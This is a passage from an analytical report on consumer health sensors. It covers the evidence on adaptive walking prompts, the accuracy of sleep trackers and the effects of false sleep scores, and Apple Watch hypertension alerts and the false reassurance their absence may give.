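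The wider evidence is similarly mixed. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies published up to June 2026. Four of the seven micro-randomised trials found an immediate benefit and three did not. Only four conventional trials reported enough data to combine. Their pooled gain was 534 steps a day, with a confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147, but their results varied so much that this average means little. The largest gain, 1,327 steps, came from a pilot study of 39 older adults, who most resemble the users of assisted living, but its control group received only an educational video. VALENTINE as a whole found no significant difference in daily steps at three or six months.

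Yang and colleagues suspect that adaptive programs add little to a simple app. In a Dutch trial, people with an adaptive program took 202 fewer steps a day than people with a plain step counter, but the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence for their suspicion, because another trial in the review found a gain of 371 steps over a Fitbit, scales and a website. Still, a maker who wants to justify the extra sensing and software has to show that the program works better than a step counter, and few trials have made that comparison.

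### What a mistimed suggestion costs

A badly timed suggestion to walk is usually only a brief distraction, but distracting a driver can kill someone. The phone could not distinguish drivers from passengers, so HeartSteps sent no suggestions to anyone moving at speed, including people on a bus. This was a sensible way to use an inaccurate sensor, because missing a suggestion does almost no harm.

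Later versions of HeartSteps relied more on the tracker. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of people with mildly raised blood pressure, lasting 90 and 270 days. Every five minutes, the software classified a person as sedentary if they had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. It then chose a few of those moments at random to send an anti-sedentary message, aiming for an average of 1.5 a day. If the server had received no tracker data for 40 minutes, the software treated the person as unavailable and sent nothing. This rule mattered in early 2020, when a server fault stopped step data from arriving for almost eight weeks. A system that read missing data as zero steps would have prompted people to get up however active they had been.

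The suggestions seemed harmless partly because of who took part in the trials. The first HeartSteps trial enrolled healthy adults. VALENTINE excluded people over 75 and anyone for whom unsupervised exercise was unsafe, and myBPmyLife excluded people with a medical reason to avoid physical activity. VALENTINE also switched to indoor suggestions when the forecast was for rain or snow. These trials support the first assumption, that a wrong suggestion does little harm, only for people who have already been screened. An 85-year-old who is unsteady on her feet could fall while following the same suggestion.

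For everyone else, the main drawback is that each interruption makes the next suggestion a little less effective. A trial that measures only the next half hour does not measure this effect.

### Do people ignore the right suggestions?

People can judge a walking suggestion without trusting the sensor, because they know whether they are in a meeting, whether their knee hurts and whether they have just come back from the shops. If they use that knowledge, they should respond more to suggestions that arrive at convenient moments.

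The first HeartSteps trial provides some evidence of this. At home or at work, a walking suggestion increased steps by about 53%, compared with 5% elsewhere. Qian and colleagues treat location as a rough guide to how easily a person can stop what they are doing. But the difference between locations was only just significant (p = 0.049), it was one of several the researchers examined, and anti-sedentary suggestions showed no such pattern. In VALENTINE, neither the time of day nor the day of the week made a consistent difference. Putting the person's name in the text did not help either.

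People also miss suggestions for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. In pilot tests of HeartSteps, participants missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket. The team therefore raised the planned average from two suggestions a day to three, so that people would see two.

The second assumption therefore has only weak support, even in a case that suits it well. It also matters less here than it would for riskier advice. A short walk is reasonable for a healthy, inactive adult at most available moments, so nearly every suggestion meets the advice threshold, and people do not need to be good at rejecting the bad ones. The first trial chose moments at random from those when the person was available, without using the tracker to find people who had been sitting for a long time.

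### Why advice that people mostly ignore can still help

The average effect of a suggestion includes the times when people ignore it. Suppose that following a walking suggestion adds 350 steps, or about three and a half minutes of walking, and that ignoring it changes nothing. An average gain of 59 steps would then mean that people followed about one suggestion in six. Each of the other five would have taken a moment of their attention.

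The total is still small. Three suggestions a day at 35 steps each add about 105 steps, or roughly a minute of walking, assuming the person is always available and does not walk less later. Because a service can send such messages to thousands of people for almost nothing, even this gain might be worthwhile if it lasted. The same calculation gives 500 steps a day at the start of the trial, so most of the potential benefit disappeared as the response faded.

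This fading differs from the loss of trust that follows false alarms because it can happen even when every suggestion is sound. Habituation may not be the only cause. Some people may have learned to get up without a prompt, which would also shrink the difference in activity between moments with and without a suggestion. If people have formed a habit, the designer can stop the messages, but people who have stopped noticing them need fewer messages or different ones.

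### Algorithms that learn when to send a suggestion

In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed a learning algorithm to ration suggestions in the second version of HeartSteps. The algorithm keeps a running "dosage" for each user. At each of the five daily decision points, it multiplies the dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the previous decision point. A single message's contribution to the dosage therefore halves in a little under three days. The dosage levels off at about 12 for someone who gets three suggestions a day, at separate decision points, and at about 4 for someone who gets one a day.

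The algorithm estimates how many extra steps a suggestion would produce in the current context, using the person's own history and data from the first trial. It also estimates how much a suggestion at the current dosage would reduce later walking. The more likely the gain is to exceed this later reduction, the more likely the algorithm is to send the suggestion. The decision always includes some randomness so that researchers can keep measuring the effect. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) develops algorithms for the same problem that also model how responsiveness recovers after a break.

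It is not yet clear how much this kind of learning helps. Only two of the 37 studies in Yang and colleagues' review used it, too few to compare it with simpler rules. Sending fewer messages may not be enough either. VALENTINE and myBPmyLife sent about one a day, a third of the rate planned for the first HeartSteps trial. VALENTINE had a clear effect only in the first month, and only among Fitbit users, while myBPmyLife had none overall.

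A newer project has changed the goal as well as the timing. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm for ADAPT, a nine-month trial scheduled to start in autumn 2026, in which 75 people will use the system. The algorithm tries to improve people's weekly ratings of how being active feels, rather than maximise their steps in the next half hour, on the theory that people keep up what they enjoy. It also tracks signs that the suggestions have become a burden, such as opening the app less, leaving the Fitbit off or skipping surveys. Because those signs can appear weeks before any change in the ratings, the algorithm counts them against sending more suggestions.

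## Sleep trackers and the effect of a wrong score

People know whether they have been sitting for an hour, but they remember little or nothing of the hours a sleep tracker measures. Many trackers reduce those hours to a single score each morning. If the score is wrongly low, the owner can ignore the advice that comes with it and still spend the day believing they slept badly.

### How a device infers sleep

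In polysomnography, a technician uses recordings of brain activity and other signals to label each 30-second period of the night as wake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Watches and bed sensors do not record brain activity, so their software infers sleep from other bodily signals.

The simplest method, actigraphy, uses only wrist movement. One clinical actigraph counts movements and labels a minute as awake if the count is above 40. Consumer watches and rings also measure the pulse, which helps because heart rate and its variability differ between stages of sleep. An under-mattress sensor uses an air-filled pad or a pressure-sensitive film to detect the small movements from each breath and heartbeat, as well as larger ones such as turning over.

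All these methods often label people as asleep when they are awake but lying still. Someone reading in bed, for example, barely moves and has a slow pulse and regular breathing. The motion detectors in the Dundalk apartments had the same weakness. Software can also mistake a restless sleeper for someone awake, but this error is usually smaller in tests, so trackers report too much sleep.

### Accuracy against polysomnography

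*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 adults with an average age of 46, some of whom had suspected sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Each participant spent one night in a Belgian hospital's sleep laboratory wearing two to four of the devices. All six devices detected more than 90% of sleep but only 29–52% of wakefulness.

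Sleep researchers call the first figure sensitivity and the second specificity, because they treat sleep as the condition to detect. A service that looks for disturbed nights needs to detect wakefulness, so it depends on specificity, the lower figure. High sensitivity is also easy to achieve, because a watch that labelled every minute of the night as sleep would score 100%.

The table shows the errors in total sleep time and compares the time people spent awake after first falling asleep with the devices' estimates. All figures except the number of people are in minutes.

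| Device | People | Average error in total sleep | Limits of agreement | Awake in the night: true average | Awake in the night: device average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | +20 | −38 to +78 | 58 | 37 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | +11 | −70 to +93 | 64 | 47 |
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | +6 | −125 to +137 | 54 | 42 |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | +24 | −101 to +150 | 61 | 42 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | +38 | −83 to +160 | 42 | 4 |
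| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | +40 | −93 to +172 | 64 | 16 |

The average errors look tolerable, but the limits of agreement look too wide. Even the Apple Watch, which had the narrowest limits, could be more than an hour too high on a single night. The Garmin band detected almost none of the time people spent awake, and it lost some or all of the data for 18 of its 43 wearers.

Sleep stages are even harder to measure. Schyvens and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Apple Watch scored 0.53, the two Fitbits just over 0.4 and the worst device 0.21. A message such as "you had little deep sleep last night" therefore rests on much weaker evidence than one about total sleep.

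Some devices do better at detecting wakefulness. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* (2025), a systematic review, gives the third-generation Oura ring a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 73–75%. The ring and the Antwerp watches were tested on different people, so this does not prove that the ring would have done better than the watches.

Older people's sleep is more broken, which makes it harder to measure. Ravindran, della Monica and colleagues (2023), in *Three Contactless Sleep Technologies Compared With Actigraphy and Polysomnography*, tested two under-mattress sensors and a bedside radar on 35 people with an average age of 71. To disturb their sleep slightly, the researchers had participants spend ten hours in bed in an unfamiliar laboratory. Participants slept for only 71% of that time. All three devices overestimated total sleep by more than 90 minutes on average. The radar was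 better than the mattress sensors at telling sleep from wakefulness, but a clinical actigraph gave more accurate totals for the night than any of the three.

Much of the extra error comes from the extra wakefulness. Suppose a tracker detects 95% of sleep and 40% of wakefulness. If a person sleeps for 7 of 8 hours in bed, the tracker overestimates their sleep by 15 minutes. If they sleep for 7.1 of 10 hours, it overestimates by 83 minutes, because it counts 60% of nearly three hours of wakefulness as sleep. Trackers therefore tend to overestimate sleep most for the people who sleep worst.

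The same tracker detects sleep lost to a late bedtime much better than sleep lost to lying awake. If its owner goes to bed an hour later and sleeps an hour less, the reported total falls by 57 minutes, but if the owner loses that hour by lying awake in bed, the total falls by only 21 minutes.

### Experiments with false scores

*Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005) describes an experiment on the effect of false sleep scores. The researchers gave 22 university staff and students with insomnia a movement sensor for the wrist and a small display for the bedside. On three mornings, the display showed a sleep quality of either 1 (poor) or 4 (good). The scores supposedly came from the sensor, but the researchers had fixed their order beforehand. After a poor score, participants reported more sleepiness and more negative thoughts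 than after a good one, and did more to protect themselves from tiredness, such as napping or cancelling plans. The sensor's real data showed no difference in sleep between the nights scored as poor and those scored as good.

The outcomes all came from the participants' own diaries, and some overlapped closely with the false score. For example, one of the negative thoughts on the list was "I didn't get enough sleep last night", which is reasonable to think after seeing a poor score. Semler and Harvey also excluded six people who did not believe the feedback, so the result applies only to people who trust their tracker.

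Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, measured performance on mental tests instead of asking people how tired they felt. They attached 50 students to recording equipment and told them it could work out the previous night's percentage of REM sleep. The experimenter then gave each student one of two figures at random: 16.2%, described as below average, or 28.7%, described as above average. The students next took a demanding test in which they added pairs of numbers from a recording. Students told the low figure got 22 of 50 answers right on average, compared with 35 for the others. How well the students thought they had slept made no difference to their scores.

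The experimenter in that study knew which figure each student had received. In a second experiment with 114 students, a different person, who did not know the figures, gave the tests, and the gap on the addition test shrank from about 13 points to 6. Students given the high figure also produced more words beginning with a given letter, 51 compared with 44. The groups did not differ significantly on two other tests, matching symbols to digits and repeating digits.

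This is some evidence that a sleep score alone can impair thinking, but the experiment gave students more reason to believe their score than a watch would. Before the test, a five-minute lesson taught them that people with little REM sleep do worse on tests of learning and memory. The experimenter also told them that people are poor judges of their own sleep. The students may have performed as they expected to, or tried less hard. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment directly, and related studies have found conflicting results on performance.

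Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018) came closer to ordinary tracker use in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*. They gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that displayed false feedback about their sleep at the time they usually got up. By evening, those given negative feedback felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and sleepier (by 0.55) than those given positive feedback. But the two groups did about equally well on a test of sustained attention, differing by only 0.12 standard deviations.

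In contrast, *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020) found that false information did affect reaction times. Researchers changed the speed of a clock to mislead 16 healthy young adults about how long they had slept. After five hours in bed, people reacted faster if they thought it had been eight, and after eight hours they reacted more slowly if they thought it had been five. The result needs confirmation because the sample was small and because the researchers had not fixed the outcomes in advance, which is why they called the analysis exploratory.

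In *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables "Unproductive"?*, Carnes (2026) gave 19 recreational runners false reports, supposedly from a wearable, on how ready they were to race. The reports again affected how people felt about their performance but barely changed their five-kilometre times. Runners rated their performance at 86 out of 100 after a good report, 74 after a bad one and 76 with no report, so the good report raised ratings much more than the bad one lowered them.

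Both insomnia studies compared good feedback with bad and had no group without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the difference was harm from the bad scores and how much was benefit from the good ones. The company NextSense registered a trial to compare inflated, deflated and accurate sleep data, but the registry lists it as terminated.

A single bad score may also have little effect on the next night's sleep. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary. After a week, each received an email with a false score, either 92 out of 100 with a happy face or 22 with an unhappy face. Among the 46 with complete data, the two groups did not differ significantly in racing thoughts at bedtime or in sleep over the following week.

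The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and one email is a weak imitation of a watch that gives a score every morning. The participants also may not have been good sleepers. Their average score on a standard sleep questionnaire was 9.3, well above the 5 that Semler and Harvey used as the cutoff for a clinically significant problem.

A false low score can therefore make people with insomnia feel worse than a false high score does, but its effect on their actual abilities is uncertain. Feeling tired is a harm if it leads someone to cancel lunch with a friend. Being free to ignore the advice does not reduce this harm, so in the formula for the value of a message it belongs in m, the burden of receiving the message at all.

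Real trackers overestimate sleep more often than they underestimate it, so many of their errors resemble the flattering feedback in these experiments. Such errors may make people feel better in the morning, but they can also lead someone who lies awake for hours to think nothing is wrong. A combined sleep or readiness score is less predictable because it may also depend on heart rate or the previous day's activity, so it can be low even after a good night's sleep.

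### Orthosomnia

In a 2017 case series, *Orthosomnia: Are Some Patients Taking the Quantified Self Too Far?*, the sleep researcher Kelly Baron and colleagues gave the name "orthosomnia" to preoccupation with tracker results. The patients had come to link their tracker data with how they felt during the day, and this had become "a perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep". Robson and colleagues cite the case series as evidence that the preoccupation can lead to sleep problems that need treatment.

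The mechanism is plausible, because trying hard to sleep and watching for signs of failure can keep people awake. However, a case series describes people who have already sought help. It can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether these patients would have worried as much without a tracker.

*Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (2024) looked for orthosomnia among 523 people. Participants counted as cases if they owned a sleep-tracking wearable, had symptoms of insomnia, scored high on a questionnaire about anxiety and preoccupation with sleep, and did not have severe general anxiety. The prevalence was 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0%, depending on the questionnaire cutoff.

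This definition does not require the tracker to have caused the worry. A woman who has slept badly for ten years and bought a watch last month to find out why would count as a case if she was anxious enough about her sleep. The survey found worse insomnia among the cases than among everyone else, but insomnia was one of the criteria. The survey therefore gives a rough count of worried, sleepless people who own trackers, and the device could have caused the worry in only some of them. To find out how many, researchers would have to follow people from before they got a tracker, or assign trackers at random.

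Older users report milder effects. *Night Watch* (2026) surveyed people aged 50 and over. On average, respondents thought their tracker had slightly improved their sleep habits, though some reported stress or anxiety from tracking. The survey did not measure whether anyone slept better.

### When tracking may help

Tracking seems most likely to help people who can change something about their sleep, such as an irregular bedtime, which wrist devices also measure relatively well. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* (2024) tested this idea with the HeartSteps method. Workers wore a device that measured their sleep, and at each opportunity software had a 50% chance of sending feedback to their phones. The researchers examined whether the feedback had a stronger effect on workers whose sleep habits were already unstable.

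Trackers can also support a coach. *Using consumer sleep trackers for sleep extension interventions* (2026) describes two trials, with 60 and 73 people, that combined a tracker with regular coaching to help participants sleep longer. They recorded their sleep on 89% and 86% of days, respectively. Participants said the tracker helped with motivation and following their goals, although some disliked wearing it or had an emotional reaction to the data. Everyone described had both the tracker and the coaching, so we cannot tell from their experience what the tracker would do alone.

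A coach can explain that one bad number means little, but most devices do not. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, a randomised trial protocol, argues that people with insomnia particularly need this guidance because their own impression of a night often differs from the recording. Many underestimate how long they sleep, so a tracker could reassure them, but comparing them with the general population, as some devices do, might make them more anxious.

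### A nightly score, a weekly trend or only a suggestion

A designer can use the same sensor data to show a score every morning, show a trend once a week, or hide the numbers and send a suggestion when one seems useful. None of the studies above compared these options directly, so designers have to choose based on the size of the errors and how people reacted in the experiments.

The nightly score is the hardest to justify. Suppose that a service warns anyone whose recorded sleep is under six hours, and that its errors follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Schyvens and colleagues found for the Withings watch. Someone who slept six and a half hours would get a false warning on about 15% of nights, and someone who slept five and a half would get no warning on 56%. With the Apple Watch's errors, the figures would be 5% and 37%. A daily score also gives an anxious user a new reason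 to worry every morning. Its main advantage is motivation, which the coached participants valued.

If the errors are independent from night to night, averaging seven nights would almost eliminate false warnings for the Withings user who sleeps for six and a half hours. But it would raise the chance of missing the person who sleeps for five and a half from 56% to 65%, because averaging reduces the random errors and leaves the watch's tendency to add 40 minutes.

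Comparing each person with their own usual week is better, because a constant error then cancels out. Schyvens and colleagues suggest that the Apple Watch and the two Fitbits could track large, lasting changes in sleep. This is reasonable, but they recorded each person for one night, so they could not test it. A trend also leaves out any wakefulness the sensor did not detect, so an extra hour awake in bed every night might lower the weekly average of recorded sleep by only 20 minutes or so.

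For older people, it may be better to plot time in bed than sleep. Ravindran and colleagues found in earlier work that contactless devices measure time in bed accurately in older people's homes. A chart of when someone goes to bed, gets up and leaves the bed at night does not include an estimate of deep sleep, and the person can check much of it from memory. It would not show when someone lies awake in bed, so the service would still have to ask how they slept.

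Sending only a suggestion avoids showing the user a doubtful number, but "try an earlier night" still implies that they slept too little the night before. The messages in the Japanese trial included feedback on the workers' measured sleep, so the trial is not evidence for hiding the data.

The suggestion also has to suit the person. An earlier night is good advice for someone who stays up late watching television, but for someone with insomnia it may only mean another hour awake in bed. Semler and Harvey list staying in bed to catch up on sleep among the habits that help keep insomnia going. A wrist or mattress sensor is bad at telling these two people apart because it records much of the time the person with insomnia lies awake as sleep. A service can tell them apart more reliably by asking whether they have trouble falling asleep once in bed.

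## Apple's hypertension notification and what its silence means

High blood pressure, or hypertension, can lead to heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure. It rarely causes symptoms, so people usually can't tell they have it. An Apple Watch feature checks for it in the background and sends most wearers no message. Whether the feature does good therefore depends partly on how many of them take the lack of a message as a sign of good health.

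### How the feature works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared Apple's hypertension notification on 11 September 2025 for adults aged 22 and over who are not pregnant and have no diagnosis of hypertension. Apple (2025) describes the method in its validation paper. About every two hours, the watch uses photoplethysmography to record the wearer's pulse for 60 seconds, if the accelerometer shows that the person is sitting still. A neural network turns each recording into numbers that describe the signal. Apple trained this network on data from more than 86,000 people, without any blood pressure readings. Simpler models, trained on data from about 9,800 people who also measured their blood pressure with a cuff at home, convert those numbers into a risk score. After 30 days, the software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest and compares the average with a fixed threshold.

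If the average is above the threshold, the wearer gets a notification of possible hypertension. It contains no blood pressure value, whereas some companies sell numerical estimates as wellness information. According to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), the notification encourages the wearer to take home readings for seven days and then consult a doctor.

The wearer gets no notification if the average is below the threshold. The same happens if the watch has collected too little data, for example because it spent the month in a drawer, or if it lacks the feature. MacRumors' *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications* (2026) warned that Apple's newest watches might go on sale without the feature while clearances were pending.

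### Apple's validation study

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a diagnosis of hypertension and asked them, for 30 days, to wear the watch at least 12 hours a day and measure their blood pressure twice a day with an upper-arm cuff. People counted as hypertensive if their average was at least 130 mmHg systolic (the pressure as the heart beats) or 80 diastolic (the pressure between beats). A month of home readings is a demanding reference method, because blood pressure varies from day to day and a single clinic reading can mislead. Apple had enough usable data for 1,863 people.

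| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 241 | 99 | 340 |
| No alert | 344 | 1,179 | 1,523 |
| Total | 585 | 1,278 | 1,863 |

Sensitivity was 41.2% (241 of 585) and specificity was 92.3% (1,179 of 1,278). The positive predictive value was 71%. Apple's paper describes the feature as notifying "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the 41% sensitivity.

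The errors clustered near the cutoff. The watch flagged 54% of people with stage 2 hypertension, which starts at 135/85, but only 30% of those with the milder stage 1. More than half of the false alerts went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but not yet high, and Apple argues that they too may benefit from talking to a doctor. Still, 130 people with stage 2 hypertension got no alert, about one in twelve of all the participants who weren't alerted.

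Some researchers use a higher cutoff for hypertension, such as 135/85 in *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England*. At that cutoff, only 151 of Apple's 340 alerts (44%) were correct, and sensitivity was 54%.

The paper also omits details that a medical journal would normally require. Folmsbee, in *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, asks how Apple found its participants and whether they could see the watch's notifications during the study. At least one figure must be a misprint, because the paper's percentages imply about 1,015 women in the final analysis but only about 960 among everyone enrolled.

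### Why Apple accepted so many misses

Apple could have caught more cases by lowering the threshold, but it chose a setting that kept false alerts rare. Folmsbee, who works in primary care, calculates that if 10 million people use the feature and 20% of them have undiagnosed hypertension, the watch will correctly alert 820,000 people, miss 1,180,000 and falsely alert 640,000. A lower threshold that cut specificity from 92% to 80% would raise the number of false alerts to 1.6 million.

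The feature also repeats its test every 30 days, giving each healthy wearer a new chance of a false alert. If errors were independent from month to month, 38% of people without hypertension would get at least one false alert within six months. The real figure seems to be much lower. In a longer study described in the FDA's summary, 86.4% of 187 people without hypertension got no alert over six 30-day periods. The watch therefore tends to make the same error about the same people. This limits the number of false alerts, but it suggests that misses persist too, so someone the watch misses in January may well get no alert in June. The summary doesn't include the six-month sensitivity figure that would settle this.

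Each false alert also takes up a doctor's time. McDonagh, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out in *Waking up to wearables* that a GP can do little with an alert without readings except start measuring the patient's blood pressure. They suggest that a validated device that shows actual readings may be preferable. Folmsbee doubts that an overstretched primary care system could handle even the correct alerts.

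Misses cause a maker less trouble than false alarms, because a person the watch fails to warn has no reason to complain. Tolerating misses is also defensible, because she would have had no warning without the watch either, but a miss leaves her no worse off only if the watch's silence does not change what she does next.

### What an alert adds, and what silence adds

An alert multiplies the wearer's odds of having hypertension by a likelihood ratio of 0.412 / 0.077 = 5.35, while the absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.588 / 0.923 = 0.64.

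Among Americans aged 60 and over who are eligible to use the feature and have no diagnosis of hypertension, about 45% have the condition. Their odds of hypertension before the watch reports anything are 45 to 55, or 0.82. An alert multiplies these odds by 5.35 to give 4.38, a probability of 81%. The absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.64 to give 0.52, so an older wearer who has received no alert still has about a 34% chance of hypertension.

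Among adults under 30, the base rate of hypertension is 14%. An alert raises a person's probability of having it to 47%, so slightly more than half of alerts in this group are wrong. Silence lowers the probability to about 10%. Silence looks more reassuring for young adults than for older ones mainly because they were already unlikely to have hypertension.

These probabilities come from a research letter that Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania, Adam Bress of the University of Utah and colleagues published in *JAMA* in February 2026. HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* reports that they took base rates from the 2017–2020 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which measures the blood pressure of a representative sample of Americans. They applied Apple's sensitivity and specificity to those rates and did not test any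 watches. The 3,983 eligible people in the survey represented 127 million adults, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. The figures for Hispanic adults below come from TechTarget's *Apple Watch could miss hypertension diagnoses in seniors*.

| Group | Probability of hypertension before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
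| All eligible adults | about 30% (implied by the other two figures) | 69% | 21% |
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

If all 127 million people wore the watch for a month, about 15 million would get a correct alert and 7 million a false one. Another 22 million who have hypertension would get no alert.

The letter depends entirely on Apple's figures, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge "may not fully capture device performance". It also applies the same sensitivity and specificity to every group, although Apple found that they vary with age. After adjustment for other differences, sensitivity was 0.69 times as high in people under 60 as in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. A sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 86% in people over 60 would roughly fit those ratios. An alert would then raise an older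 wearer's probability of hypertension to 75% instead of 81%. Silence would lower it to 31% instead of 34%, so the conclusion about silence would barely change.

The base rates are also uncertain. University of Utah Health (2026) notes that many people's blood pressure differs between home and a doctor's office, and survey staff cannot follow each person for a month as Apple did. Where hypertension is uncommon, random variation in the readings pushes more people over the cutoff than under it, so the 14% for young adults may be too high. This matters less for older people, because nearly half of them are over the cutoff.

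### The dispute over false reassurance

The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* reports on an editorial by experts including researchers at Harvard's school of public health. They objected that people expect a screening test to be good at ruling out a disease, but this one misses 59% of cases. They warned that people could defer care and be diagnosed late, and called the feature "not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening".

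Apple responds that the feature is not a screening test. It works passively on a watch that people already own, and Apple reminds users during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. The FDA's statement of intended use includes a similar warning. Bress told TechTarget that the feature supplements standard cuff screening but does not replace it.

The editorial and Apple's paper agree on how people should use the watch but differ on how people will use it, and neither has data on actual use. A reminder during setup is weak protection, because the wearer sees it once and may then go years without an alert. Apple ran eight studies of how people understood and used the feature, but its paper does not report how many participants could explain what the absence of an alert meant.

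False reassurance could cancel the benefit of the alerts. Of every 1,000 wearers with undiagnosed hypertension, 412 get an alert and 588 do not. Suppose an alert raises a person's chance of having a cuff check this year by 30 percentage points. That produces about 124 extra checks. If getting no alert lowers the chance by 21 points among the other 588, about 124 checks are lost, and no more cases are found than without the feature. If an alert raises the chance by only 10 points, a drop of 7 points is enough to cancel the gain.

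This result does not depend on the base rate, so it applies to both young and old wearers. It treats all cases as equal, which slightly undervalues the watch because it is better at finding severe hypertension. Even so, the deterrent effect of silence can be smaller than the effect of an alert and still cancel the benefit, because more people with hypertension receive no alert than receive one.

The advice threshold from the water example makes the supplement argument more precise. At a 34% probability of hypertension, a cuff check is worthwhile as long as finding one case is worth about two needless checks, which it surely is. An older wearer should therefore have her blood pressure measured whether or not the watch alerts her. This is consistent with the usual guidance, which *Impact of Smartwatch Hypertension Notification Feature* gives as a cuff check every year from the age of 40 and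 every three to five years for younger adults without risk factors.

For someone who already follows that guidance, the watch adds little beyond an earlier warning between checks. It has most to offer people who never get checked, but they could also take the absence of an alert as another reason not to get checked. Better sensors will not easily solve this. To bring an older person's probability of hypertension down to 5% after a month without an alert, a watch with the same specificity would need a sensitivity of about 94%. It would be much easier to send every older wearer a yearly reminder to use a cuff, regardless of the watch's data.

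### What people do after an alert or after silence

Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* reported in 2025 that the feature was expected to notify about a million people in its first year. No published study appears to have followed people who were notified to see how many bought a cuff, saw a doctor or received treatment. In June 2026, McDonagh and colleagues were still calling for research on how wearables affect doctors' workload and decisions. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension* describes follow-up work by Bress's team, which will estimate the number of false alerts and missed cases by region, income and education. These estimates will not show how people respond to an alert.

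The closest evidence on behaviour comes from *Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults*, a study of watches that measure blood pressure. About 10% of participants had received a hypertension risk alert, and those with more alerts took readings more often. Alerts could prompt people to check, but people who take more readings may also have more chances to trigger an alert. The study was cross-sectional, so it compared different people instead of following the same people before and after an alert. Among people with hypertension, monitoring dropped after the seventh alert. This resembles the fading response to walking suggestions, although probably few people had received that many alerts.

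Smartwatches have sent alerts about irregular heart rhythms for longer than they have sent alerts about high blood pressure. The rhythm alerts are meant to detect atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* discusses three studies, by Apple, Huawei and Fitbit, with more than a million participants in total. The studies recruited volunteers with an average age between 35 and 47, and reported how often their devices sent notifications. The sensitivity of the alerts in different populations is still unknown, because measuring it would require heart recordings from people whom the watch did not flag. A wearer who has had no rhythm alert therefore cannot do the calculation that Apple's blood pressure study makes possible.

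False rhythm alerts can be very common among older people. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, 3,820 people in Japan with hypertension, all aged about 60 or over, used a home heart monitor for three months. The device reported possible atrial fibrillation at least once in 1,700 of them. Physicians who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in 220, or 13% of those alerted. The device was a dedicated monitor rather than a watch, but its users faced the same decision as watch users about whether to see a doctor.

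Some people react to such alerts far more strongly than the evidence justifies. *An Apple (Watch) a Day*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, cites a 2020 case in which repeated notifications of atrial fibrillation led to anxiety and needless visits to doctors and emergency rooms. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and people who are falsely reassured are even harder to find because they do not go to a clinic.

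More wearers will soon be in this position. Mehta (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, reports that Google brought blood pressure trends to its Pixel Watches in September 2026. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced a further passive detection system in November. A company launching such a feature could measure false reassurance directly by switching it on for a random half of consenting watch owners and comparing how many people in each half have a cuff check over the next year. The comparison would have to include wearers who never got an alert.

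## Home sensors that flag urinary tract infections in people with dementia

A person with dementia may be unable to report that urinating hurts, and may struggle to understand a message on a watch or tablet. Systems that monitor this group for infections therefore send alerts to a clinical team, which can check them by telephoning, visiting or ordering a urine test. But urine tests can also be wrong, and a false alert can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

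A urinary tract infection (UTI) is a bacterial infection of the bladder, the kidneys or the passages that carry urine. Typical symptoms are pain and a frequent, urgent need to urinate, but older people may instead become confused or drowsy, or fall. Severe cases lead to sepsis, which can be fatal. People with dementia occupy over a fifth of UK hospital beds, and UTIs account for 9% of those beds, according to Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2024) in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*.

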